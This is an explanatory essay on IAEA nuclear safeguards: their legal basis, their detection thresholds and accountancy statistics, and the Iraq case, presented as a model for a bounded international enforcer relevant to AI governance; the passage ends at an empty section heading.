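# IAEA Safeguards as a Bounded International Enforcer

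## The agency, its treaties and what "bounded" means here

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Under its founding treaty, the Statute, which entered into force in 1957, the agency promotes the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use the help they receive for military purposes. These checks are called safeguards. They use accounting, inspection and analysis to verify that nuclear material (uranium, plutonium and thorium in the forms that the Statute defines) does not go into weapons. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025.

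In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the agency inspected its declared nuclear sites. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace the failure mainly to the design of the safeguards system; some of the hidden work had gone on in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Member states responded by giving the agency more power, above all through the Additional Protocol of 1997, a further agreement that gives it more information and wider access. Almost thirty years later, its inspections still centre on nuclear material and the activities that produce or use it, and inspectors still enter a country on terms that its government has accepted. The puzzle is why the agency's powers did not keep growing to cover missiles, bomb design and disarmament in general,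 as one might expect after such a public failure and the new powers that followed.

Writers on advanced AI study the agency because it is the best-known working example of an international body that enters sovereign states to inspect a technology with civil and military uses. Anyone designing an enforcer for AI would want it to be strong enough to catch cheating but unlikely to extend its authority beyond AI, and the agency has a decades-long record on both points.

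### The Statute and the bodies that act under it

The Statute of the IAEA opened for signature in October 1956, twelve years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now accounts for most of the agency's inspection work. The Statute's drafters expected members to make nuclear material available to the agency, which would store it or pass it on to projects in other countries and send inspectors to follow it there. The inspectors have wide powers under Article XII, which gives them access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material, and to anyone whose job involves it. The agency can also require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with it, to prevent stockpiling. But these powers apply only to the agency's own projects and to other arrangements whose parties ask for safeguards, and Article III requires the agency to respect the sovereign rights of states.

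The Secretariat consists of the Director General and the staff, including inspectors. The Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval, and has authority over the staff. Staff may not take instructions from any government. The Statute also requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, even though it would need inspectors, which suggests the founders wanted a modest body.

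States decide cases in the Board of Governors, which has 35 members. The outgoing Board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, along with the most advanced state in any region that the ten leave out, so the countries with the largest nuclear industries have near-permanent seats. The General Conference elects another 22 members under regional quotas. Each governor has one vote and most decisions need a simple majority, so no state has a veto, not even those with near-permanent seats.

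All members sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year. It approves the budget and can discuss anything within the Statute, though on safeguards it mostly makes recommendations. An amendment to the Statute needs a two-thirds vote in the Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members, and a member that objects to an amendment may leave the agency. The Board reports violations to the UN Security Council, which is separate from the agency and whose five permanent members have vetoes.

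### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the model agreement

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) changed inspection from something done on request into a general duty. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and every other party agrees to forgo nuclear weapons. Article III, reproduced in the preamble to the IAEA's agreement with Iran, commits each non-nuclear-weapon party to accept the agency's safeguards for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that promise. The treaty relies on the IAEA's existing inspectorate rather than creating its own, so it also depends on a Board and a budget that were set up for other purposes.

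A committee open to all the agency's member states met from June 1970 to March 1971 to work out what the duty meant in practice, and the Board approved the result by consensus that April. The text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153 after its number in a series of information circulars. Each state uses it as a template to negotiate its own comprehensive safeguards agreement, so called because the agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities.

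Part I of the template sets out the undertakings. The state accepts safeguards on all such material, and the agency has both the right and the obligation to ensure that they are applied. To protect the state, the agency must avoid hampering economic development, ask for the minimum of information and guard industrial secrets. Part II sets out procedures, and paragraph 28 gives their objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive device. Diversion includes removal for weapons or for "purposes unknown", so inspectors can raise the matter when material is missing without explanation and do not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb.

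Rosenthal and colleagues find a mismatch between the agreements' undertakings and their procedures. The undertakings cover all nuclear material, whether or not the state has reported it, while the procedures mostly direct inspectors to places and stocks that the state has declared. The agreements call for both correctness (what the state declared is accurate) and completeness (it declared everything it had to), but until 1991 the agency spent almost all its effort on correctness. Rosenthal and colleagues blame both the text of the agreements and the habits that grew up around it.

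### Why inspectors follow the material

Nuclear material moves through a chain of plants called the fuel cycle. Miners dig up uranium ore, and mills and conversion plants purify it and change its chemical form. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share slightly for most power reactors and much further for weapons. Fabrication plants make the enriched uranium into fuel. Reactors burn the fuel and create plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. The rest goes to storage or waste. Full safeguards start once the uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel, and the routine procedures of IAEA model agreements do not cover mines and ore mills.

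A bomb-maker can thus get usable material by enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and both require specialised facilities. The negotiators of INFCIRC/153, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, regarded getting this material as the main hurdle to acquiring nuclear weapons, and they built the system around it. A state that cannot get the material cannot build a nuclear weapon, whatever progress it makes on everything else. Material is also much easier to check than the rest of a weapons project. An inspector can weigh and sample uranium and compare the results with a ledger, but design work happens on paper and in computers, and conventional explosives and fast electronics have many other uses.

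The choice also left gaps in what states had to report. A country that wants gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, has to make rotors and test them mechanically long before it feeds in any uranium. Under the practice that developed around INFCIRC/153, a state had to tell the agency little or nothing about this work. Until 1992, the standard arrangement let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived to submit a plant's design, so a government could nearly finish a secret enrichment plant and remain in compliance. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that such limits were essential in 1970 to keep the system affordable and technically sound, and that some became harder to defend as enrichment and plutonium processing got cheaper and easier to obtain. The Additional Protocol extended reporting to much fuel-cycle work that involves no nuclear material, but its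 equipment lists leave out all dual-use items, including those useful for weaponization, the work of turning material into an explosive device.

### A normal year of safeguards

Inspection starts with the state's own declarations. Under the IAEA model agreement, a government sends an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also supplies the designs of its plants. The government and the agency then divide the sites into material balance areas, zones in which they can measure everything that enters and leaves, and agree on the "strategic points" where inspectors will work. After that, the government reports within 30 days of the end of any month in which stocks changed, and within 30 days of each physical stocktaking.

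Inspectors check those reports against the operator's records, make their own measurements, take samples, and use seals and surveillance to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. On routine visits they may go only to the strategic points and the records. A plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent gets at least 24 hours' notice, and most other places get a week, though the agency may make some routine inspections unannounced. The state can object to a particular inspector and can send an escort. Inspection time is also capped. The allowance for each reactor is 50 inspector-days, a sixth of the 300-day working year defined in the text, and the agency can spread the total across all the reactors and sealed stores in the country.

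The arithmetic at the centre of all this is short:

Book inventory = last physical count + additions − removals

Material unaccounted for = book inventory − new physical count

Suppose a fuel plant counts 500 kg of uranium, then receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. The books should show 520 kg. If the next count finds 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. This doesn't by itself mean that anyone stole it, since scales err and some material sticks in pipes, and the agency has to state the limits of accuracy alongside the figure. Inspectors have to distinguish measurement error from a theft kept small enough to look like it.

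The Secretariat then evaluates each state as a whole, rather than plant by plant as it did for a long time, and reports its conclusions to the Board once a year. The strongest is the "broader conclusion", which finds that all nuclear material in a country, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities. In a June 2026 statement to the Board, published by the EEAS (the EU's diplomatic service), the EU noted that the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states. The evaluation was still going on for another 63 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. An unfinished evaluation does not imply suspicion, but it means the agency is not yet offering its strongest assurance.

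In most cases the Board has nothing to decide. When the Director General brings it a problem, the IAEA model agreement lets it call on the state to take "essential and urgent" action without delay. The Board may also find that the agency is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place, and report this to the Security Council. This standard has to be lower than proof of diversion, because a state can prevent inspectors from getting that proof by keeping them out. Before acting, the Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

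### Verifying and enforcing

The agency's work is mostly verification, which means checking whether a state's account of its nuclear material is true. It does very little enforcement, which means penalising a state to make it change course. Under the IAEA Statute, the Board can call on a state to correct a violation and must report the violation to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the General Conference can suspend the state's rights as a member. These measures would hurt a country that depended on the agency for its nuclear programme, but few countries with the means to build a bomb depend on it. Economic sanctions and military force are left to the Security Council, or to states acting on their own.

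Iran's position in mid-2026 shows how far apart the two activities can be. In a joint statement with three allies, published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the British government recalled that the Board had found Iran in non-compliance a year before. In an IAEA statement (2026), the Director General told the same Board meeting that inspectors had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium since June 2025. His written report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), went to the Board and the Security Council in parallel. The agency could quantify and publish what it had been unable to verify, but it had no means of its own to compel access. Calling it an enforcer therefore makes sense only if one counts the whole chain, from its inspectors to the Security Council.

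### Four measures of "bounded"

A bounded enforcer has limits on its subject matter, its access, its means of coercion and the states it covers, and those limits last when someone tries to extend them. Lasting limits are the harder requirement, because almost any organisation is narrow when it is founded. Each limit can change without the others. For example, the Additional Protocol considerably widened the IAEA's access but did not change its means of coercion.

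Subject matter is what the body may look into. For the agency, this is nuclear material and, since 1997, much of the industry around it. The Statute allows the Board to add substances to the definition of nuclear material. The IAEA model agreement greatly weakens that power, because an addition made after a state's agreement is in force binds the state only once the state accepts it.

Access concerns where inspectors may go, how soon, and whom they may see. The agency can ask for a special inspection, beyond the routine ones, when it finds its information inadequate, but it must consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access unless the Board declares the matter essential and urgent. Custom can evidently narrow access further than the written rules do. Rosenthal and colleagues report that people came to see special inspections as confrontational, and as a step the Director General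 should take only with a compelling case.

Coercion means what the body can do to an unwilling state by its own decision. The agency scores close to zero on this measure. A human or automated enforcer that scored high could be frightening even if it covered very few subjects.

IAEA safeguards cover most countries but are least extensive in those that already have nuclear weapons. By the IAEA's count in June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. The non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT must accept comprehensive safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only on what they volunteer, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, have agreements that cover only particular items.

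## The quantities and deadlines that define what inspectors look for

The model agreement requires inspectors to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" in a "timely" way, but it doesn't specify how many kilograms or weeks that means. The agency had to choose the numbers itself. It publishes them in a glossary that has no legal status, but they have shaped inspections for decades.

### How much

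In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) lists these significant quantities:

| Material | Significant quantity |
| --- | --- |
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| High-enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes |
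| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The first three are "direct use" materials, which can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Uranium-233 is an isotope that reactors make from thorium. A bomb-maker has to process the other materials first, so their thresholds are higher. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain about 70 kg of uranium-235, close to the 75 kg threshold for low-enriched uranium. Enrichment leaves some uranium-235 behind, which helps explain why a state would need to start with so much more than the 25 kg threshold for highly enriched uranium.

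The figures also allow for waste, because converting material to metal and shaping it leaves some behind in the equipment. A state must therefore take more from its stocks than the finished device will contain. For this reason the IAEA warns against confusing a significant quantity with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

Iran's stockpile shows how to use the table. Before the agency lost access in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The 25 kg threshold counts only the uranium-235, so the first step is to work out how much of that there is:

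440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

Dividing 440.9 by 25 directly would give the wrong answer, 17.6. Even 10.6 is slightly too high if some of the material is below 60 per cent, as "up to" allows. It is also the number of significant quantities, not the number of weapons Iran could make, which would depend on the design and on how much material was lost in production.

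### How soon

The deadlines come from estimates of conversion time, the time a state would need to turn material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's 2001 edition of the glossary sets a timeliness goal for each category of material, and the goals roughly follow those estimates:

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
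| The same materials as pure compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

To arrive at the conversion times, the agency imagines a state that is very well prepared. It already has every plant it needs, has practised with dummy components, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The clock stops when the metal parts are ready, and the estimate leaves out transport and final assembly. As NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains, the goals then determine how often inspectors visit. (NPEC, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, is a research group in Washington that has long criticised the agency's claims about fuel plants.)

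These pessimistic assumptions help keep the inspectors' job narrow. If planners assume the rest of the bomb is finished, inspectors don't need to know how far the designers have got to decide when to count the plutonium, and they can leave weaponization out of the routine schedule.

The deadlines are less cautious than the assumptions. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have bomb components in ten days, while the goal allows a month for detection. The rules also change sharply at 20 per cent enrichment, though the uranium itself changes little. Uranium at 19.9 per cent has a threshold of 75 kg of uranium-235 and a one-year goal, but at 20 per cent the threshold falls to 25 kg and the goal to one month. Any such rule needs a cutoff, and a state can keep its stock just below it.

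In the 2001 edition, the deadlines could already be longer where the agency had concluded that a state had no undeclared material or activities. The 2022 edition keeps the significant quantities and conversion times but no longer gives general deadlines in months, as the agency has moved from uniform criteria for each type of facility to targets set for each state.

### Closing the balance

An operator closes the balance by comparing the books with a new count. The agency calls the difference material unaccounted for (MUF). For the fuel plant with 520 kg on its books and 518 kg in the count, MUF is 2 kg.

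Whether 2 kg is worrying depends on the plant. A reactor holds fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, so MUF should be zero. If an assembly is missing, someone has either made a mistake in the records or moved it. A fuel plant handles powder, liquid and gas, which the operator has to weigh and sample, so some difference between the records and the stock is normal. MUF can even be negative, when the plant appears to have gained material.

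The next step is to work out how large a difference measurement errors alone could produce. The operator combines the errors of all the measurements into one standard error, written σMUF. In the 1970s the agency used operating experience to set the relative error that each kind of plant should achieve under normal conditions: 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.3 per cent for uranium fuel fabrication, 0.5 per cent for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 per cent for separate waste stores.

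At the fuel plant, the standard error is roughly 0.3 per cent of 520 kg, or about 1.6 kg, so the missing 2 kg is about 1.3 standard errors. Analysts usually investigate a result more than two or three standard errors from zero, so this one would pass. Someone could still have taken material, because the measurements are too coarse to show a loss this small.

The alarm threshold sets a trade-off between two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the test finds a loss although nothing is missing. The 2001 edition puts the usual probability of this at 5 per cent or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1 per cent as an example. The other error is missing a real diversion, which has probability β, so the detection probability is 1 − β. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed diversions. Reducing both requires better measurements or more data.

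Someone diverting nuclear material can leave the records accurate and hope the loss is mistaken for measurement error (the agency calls this "diversion into MUF"). Or they can falsify the records so that the books balance but some containers hold less than labelled. Inspectors can catch this falsification only by measuring containers themselves and comparing the results with the operator's figures.

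They can't measure everything, so they take a random sample. The agency's formula for its size is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers and D is the number that a thief would have to empty to get the amount the inspectors are looking for. Suppose a store has 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief would have to empty four cans to get 8 kg. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those four, inspectors must check 88 cans. A 50 per cent chance takes 32 cans, and a 20 per cent chance takes 11. The 2022 edition lists these three probabilities as its common verification levels. The real chance of detection can be lower, since an instrument may fail to detect that a can is short.

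### The trouble with large plants

The same method runs into difficulty at a large reprocessing plant. If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, closes its balance annually and achieves the expected 1 per cent error, the standard error is 80 kg.

With a 5 per cent false-alarm probability, the alarm goes off when MUF exceeds 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. But a thief who took exactly 132 kg would escape half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push the result below the threshold as above it. To have a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.65 standard errors above the threshold:

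3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

264 kg ÷ 8 kg = 33 significant quantities

So the smallest diversion this test would reliably detect is 33 times the amount it is supposed to detect. If someone took a single significant quantity over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if nobody took anything.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised this problem in a 1990 paper for the Washington-based Nuclear Control Institute. NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls the paper seminal and uses it to argue that technical and political obstacles keep the agency from meeting its own detection goals at large plutonium plants. NPEC would rather the agency improve basic accountancy at declared plants than concentrate on integrated safeguards, which combine the older measures with those of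 the Additional Protocol and allow lighter inspection at some sites. NPEC's *Unsafeguardable* lists uranium enrichment, fuel manufacturing and reprocessing plants among the hardest places to safeguard.

The agency's founders had reason to expect these limits. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching materials, witnesses at US congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 expected that as much as 10 per cent of nuclear fuel production could go unaccounted for even under strict inspection, and that the agency would detect military diversions only some time afterwards.

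One remedy is to close the balance more often. In the most developed version, which the IAEA calls near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed running figures and shares them with the agency almost as they come in. Monthly balances at the same plant would each cover about 667 kg of plutonium. If the error stayed at 1 per cent, and ignoring material still in the pipes and tanks, inspectors could detect a sudden loss of 22 kg in one month. That is far less than 264 kg, but still almost three significant quantities.

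Slow theft is harder to detect. If the monthly errors were purely random, they would partly cancel out over the year, and the detectable annual loss would fall to about 76 kg. But some errors are systematic. A badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every month, and repeating the measurement doesn't reduce the error. If all the errors were systematic, the detectable annual loss would return to 264 kg. Real plants fall between these two figures. More frequent testing also means more false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year.

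### Seals and cameras

The other remedy is to make it hard to move material unnoticed. The agency treats accountancy as its fundamental measure and adds containment and surveillance to it. Containment means the walls, containers and lids that keep material in place, and surveillance means watching, usually with cameras. Together they preserve what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge" between visits.

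A seal leaves evidence if someone opens a container, but doesn't prevent them from opening it. Passive seals have unique markings and can be used only once. Active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that keeps an encrypted record of every opening and closing. Inspectors have to check the seal, how it is attached, and the container, because someone could cut into the container without breaking the seal. Unattended instruments can also measure radiation continuously and, if the state agrees, send the data to IAEA headquarters in Vienna.

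All this saves a great deal of work, because inspectors don't need to remeasure a container whose seal is intact. At a reprocessing plant, cameras and radiation monitors can also show movements that a yearly balance would never reveal. Miller's 264 kg is the limit of the balance test alone, so it doesn't mean that a thief could remove that much undetected. How much the other measures add is harder to determine. It can't be calculated from the same equation, because it depends on which routes out of the plant the designers thought to cover.

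A broken seal or a blank camera recording doesn't necessarily mean that material is missing, so the agency has to measure again to find out. At a bulk plant, the new measurement is subject to the same errors that made the cameras necessary.

In a press release, NPPP (2014), a nuclear proliferation research project at the University of Texas at Austin, reported accounting failures in Japan, France, Britain and Iran. It noted that experts had discussed better safeguards for decades and gave three reasons they had not been put into practice: industry's dislike of intrusive inspections, worries about sovereignty, and cost. Better instruments would not directly address any of these, although cheaper ones might help with cost.

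### Are the thresholds too high?

The 8 kg and 25 kg figures are also disputed. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, a paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council (an American environmental group), Cochran and Paine (1995) argued that a pure fission weapon can be made with much less. The Nagasaki bomb, an early design, contained about 6 kg of plutonium, which gives their argument some support.

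The best defence of the agency's values is that they are explicitly approximate and describe what a state would have to remove from its stocks, including what it would lose in processing. A state that lost a quarter of its plutonium in processing would need 8 kg to end up with 6 kg. This defence is reasonable for a first bomb made by inexperienced people. It is weaker for a skilled state, or for one making several weapons, because much of what is lost the first time is scrap that can be recycled. On balance, the critics seem right that 8 kg is no longer a cautious figure for every state.

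Lower thresholds would matter much more at some sites than at others. In the store with 200 cans, halving the plutonium threshold to 4 kg would raise the sample from 88 cans to 137 to keep the same 90 per cent chance of detection. At the big reprocessing plant, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would still be 264 kg, though it would count as 66 significant quantities instead of 33. Catching smaller thefts at such plants requires better measurements. The alternative is to build fewer plants, and NPPP recommended that countries freeze the expansion of spent-fuel recycling.

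### What the numbers limit

Numbers like these limit an inspectorate partly by fixing how much work it does. Once the agency has chosen a quantity and a detection probability, the sampling formula gives the number of cans to check, and a manager who wants to check twice as many needs a reason. The numbers also define when inspectors are finished, whereas an inspectorate with the vaguer task of making sure that nothing suspicious was going on could never finish. Under the 2001 edition, a discrepancy in the records becomes a possible anomaly when it involves at least one significant quantity. Inspectors fully meet their goal for a plant when they complete the prescribed checks and resolve every anomaly of that size in time.

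The operator and the state can also check the agency's result, because all three test the same figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) against its standard error. A government that thinks it has been wrongly accused can therefore challenge the measurement or the arithmetic. This protects states from inspectors who simply distrust them, and protects inspectors from being accused of acting on distrust.

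Material accounting cannot detect a secret plant that uses its own secret uranium, because every term in the balance equation refers to material that someone has reported. Such a plant adds nothing to the opening stock, receipts, shipments or closing stock, so the books for the declared plants can still balance perfectly. (A computing threshold for AI would have the same weakness if it relied on developers to report their own machines.) Before 1991 the agency could meet its targets at every declared site in a country and still miss a weapons programme. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that safeguards were effective at deterring diversion from declared stocks, which suggests that the numbers served their intended purpose, but they were a poor measure of the agency's ability to find undeclared programmes, which Iraq showed to be necessary.

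Organisations tend to direct staff and money towards targets they can measure. Between 1988 and 1995 the agency wrote its Safeguards Criteria, which set out the checks for each type of facility and how often to make them, regardless of which state it was in. An inspector who followed them closely had little reason to consider a building that wasn't on the list. The agreements also restricted where inspectors could go, so the arithmetic was not solely to blame.

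The agency now looks for undeclared material too, and it still uses the significant quantity to do so. Its analysts map the routes by which a state could acquire one significant quantity, including routes through hidden plants. One example in the 2022 edition begins with the diversion of spent fuel, continues with undeclared reprocessing at a declared plant and ends with conversion to metal at a secret site. Analysts have neither a material balance for the secret site nor a σMUF to test it against, so this part of the work relies much more on judgement.

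The table of significant quantities is the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions, years after Cochran and Paine attacked it, even though no treaty fixes the values in kilograms and they look easy to change. Lowering the thresholds would have required more inspections, which the agency would have had to pay for and governments and plant operators would have had to tolerate. Raising them would have been hard to defend in public.

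## What Iraq hid before 1991 and what inspectors did there afterwards

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors came twice a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, just south of Baghdad. They checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), these areas made up little more than a quarter of the site. From spring 1988, Iraqi engineers were secretly enriching uranium in Building 80, in another part of the centre.

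### The hidden programme

In June 1981 Israel bombed a French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha. Albright (1997), who took part in the inspections after the 1991 war, dates Iraq's formal decision to enrich uranium to later that year in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. He reports that Iraqi scientists preferred electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned. A separator turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged particles and bends it with a large magnet. Uranium-235 is slightly lighter than the rest of the uranium, so it follows a tighter curve and lands in a different collector. The method is slow and expensive, but it was well described in open publications and the main equipment was not on export control lists.

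The production plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build it in 1987 and buried the power lines to hide how much electricity it used. The plan was for 90 separators making about 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. Iraq also began a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, which might survive if someone found and destroyed the first. By January 1991 it had installed eight separators at Tarmiya and none at Ash Sharqat, and the eight kept breaking down. Using the amounts that Albright gives for Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, the whole electromagnetic programme had produced

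640 g × 0.072 + 685 g × 0.04 = 73 g of uranium-235

This is about a thousandth of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Iraq was still years from a bomb by this route.

The 15 kg that Iraq was aiming for would have contained about 14 kg of uranium-235, just over half of the agency's 25 kg threshold. If Iraq's designers thought this was enough for a first weapon, as their schedule suggests, critics who considered the threshold too high had a real case to cite.

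A rival group worked on centrifuges at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, with extensive German help. It had one working carbon-fibre machine. Dillon and Baute, in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, put its output at about 2 separative work units (the usual measure of enrichment effort) a year. Making 1 kg of weapon-usable uranium takes about 200 units, so the machine would have needed about a century. Iraq wanted a thousand of these machines, which would have made about 10 kg a year.

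Iraq meant to develop and build the weapons at Al Atheer, a complex still under construction in January 1991. A group at the Al Qa Qaa explosives factory worked on explosive lenses, which are blocks of explosive shaped to squeeze the bomb's core evenly from all sides. The first weapon was due in 1991 under a 1988 plan.

Iraq had also collected nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, almost 40 significant quantities. Thorne traces some of it to Brazil, Niger and Portugal and the rest to domestic ores, from which Iraq extracted uranium while making fertiliser. At Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium from material irradiated in one of the reactors that inspectors visited.

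### The plan to use the safeguarded fuel

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to build a bomb within six months. They had no enriched uranium of their own to speak of, but they did have reactor fuel under safeguards. FAS's *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of agency reports by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the stock as of April 1991:

| Fuel | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
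| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh | 12.6 kg | 0.5 |
| Irradiated | 35.6 kg | 1.4 |
| Total | 48.2 kg | 1.9 |

Engineers were to extract the uranium from the fuel, enrich part of it further in a set of 50 centrifuges and convert it to metal. Bombing in January 1991 destroyed the equipment they needed at Tuwaitha. Albright thinks Iraq might otherwise have had a device by the summer or end of 1991, while FAS reports an Iraqi estimate of late 1992 at the earliest. The later date seems more likely because the agency found no practical progress on the 50 centrifuges.

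According to the UN Security Council (1995), extraction never began, and inspectors found all the fuel in May 1991. The material accounts for the declared stock were therefore correct. But if the plan had gone ahead, inspectors might not have detected the diversion in time. They visited twice a year, so Iraq could have had nearly six months' start, well beyond the agency's timeliness goals for either kind of fuel.

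### Why inspectors missed the rest

Iraq had no duty to report some of this work, and other parts broke its safeguards agreement. The enrichment workshop in Building 80 was a clear violation, but the building was not among the agreed strategic points, so inspectors on a routine visit to the site had no right to enter it.

The buildings at Ash Sharqat were 80 to 90 per cent complete, but Iraq did not expect to install separators there until the mid-1990s. Under the 180-day rule for submitting designs, Iraq probably did not have to tell the agency about the plant yet. Iraq did not have this excuse for Tarmiya, where the separators were already enriching uranium in 1990.

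Full safeguards also began at too late a stage in the fuel cycle to cover uranium extraction at the Al Qaim fertiliser plant, which helps explain how Iraq built up a stock unnoticed. This gap doesn't excuse Iraq's failure to report the uranium it later turned into metal and separator feed.

The IAEA had no record of Iraq's equipment imports, because neither Iraq nor its suppliers had to report them. According to FAS, Iraq imported 100 tons of special steel for centrifuge rotors and enough other parts and materials for several thousand machines. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who became a deputy leader of the inspections, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Western intelligence agencies had followed the centrifuge programme for years and that European newspapers often discussed it. Kelley adds that the United States knew about Al Qaim and the IAEA did not. Inspectors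 had little hard information of their own and habitually looked only at declared material.

The agency could have asked Iraq for a special inspection in the 1980s, and press reports might have justified the request. Inspectors probably wouldn't have found much, because Iraq could have cleared the buildings while diplomats argued over access, as it tried to do in 1991. But a refusal would at least have given the Board something to act on. The agency has used its right to special inspections only twice, in Romania and North Korea, both times after the Gulf War. Kelley thinks it has forfeited the right by using it so rarely.

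### Inspection without consent

The Security Council set the ceasefire terms in resolution 687 of 3 April 1991. Iraq had to give up nuclear weapons, weapon-usable material, components, and research and manufacturing facilities. The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to designate extra nuclear sites for inspection.

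On 15 April, Blix set up an Action Team of a leader, three senior professionals and two clerical staff. They assembled a larger group for each mission. The team worked outside the normal safeguards department and reported to Blix and the Security Council. Under its mandate, inspectors could go anywhere at any time, see any document and question anyone. Iraq had no say over the inspectors' nationality.

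The first mission reached Iraq in mid-May. Bombing had wrecked Tuwaitha, and the Iraqis had stripped the buildings and scattered debris to hide what they had done there. At Tarmiya, Thorne recalls, the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply that didn't fit Iraq's claim that the site was a transformer factory. Veterans of the wartime American enrichment programme then studied the inspectors' photographs. Reconnaissance pictures also showed that, right after the team had left, Iraqis dug up large discs near Tuwaitha that turned out to be separator magnets.

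In June a second team tracked the magnets to a military camp, but the Iraqis kept the team out for three days and moved the magnets. The team traced them to a camp at Falluja and arrived without warning. While guards blocked the front gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others followed the convoy by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. On 7 July, under growing pressure from the Security Council, Iraq declared several enrichment methods but still called the programme peaceful.

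Inspectors found the evidence of a weapons programme in two office buildings in Baghdad in September. Kelley says that American intelligence had identified the buildings and that about 90 per cent of the inspectors were American. At the first building, the Iraqis took back the documents by force and held them for about six hours, removing some. But inspectors had hidden a few on themselves, including a progress report that identified Al Atheer as the site where the weapons were to be developed and produced. At the second building, the team refused to give up the documents it had found. The Iraqis held the team in the car park from 24 to 28 September, in front of television cameras, before letting it leave with the papers. In October, Iraq admitted to weaponization research and to the purpose of Al Atheer.

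### What the team destroyed and what it still missed

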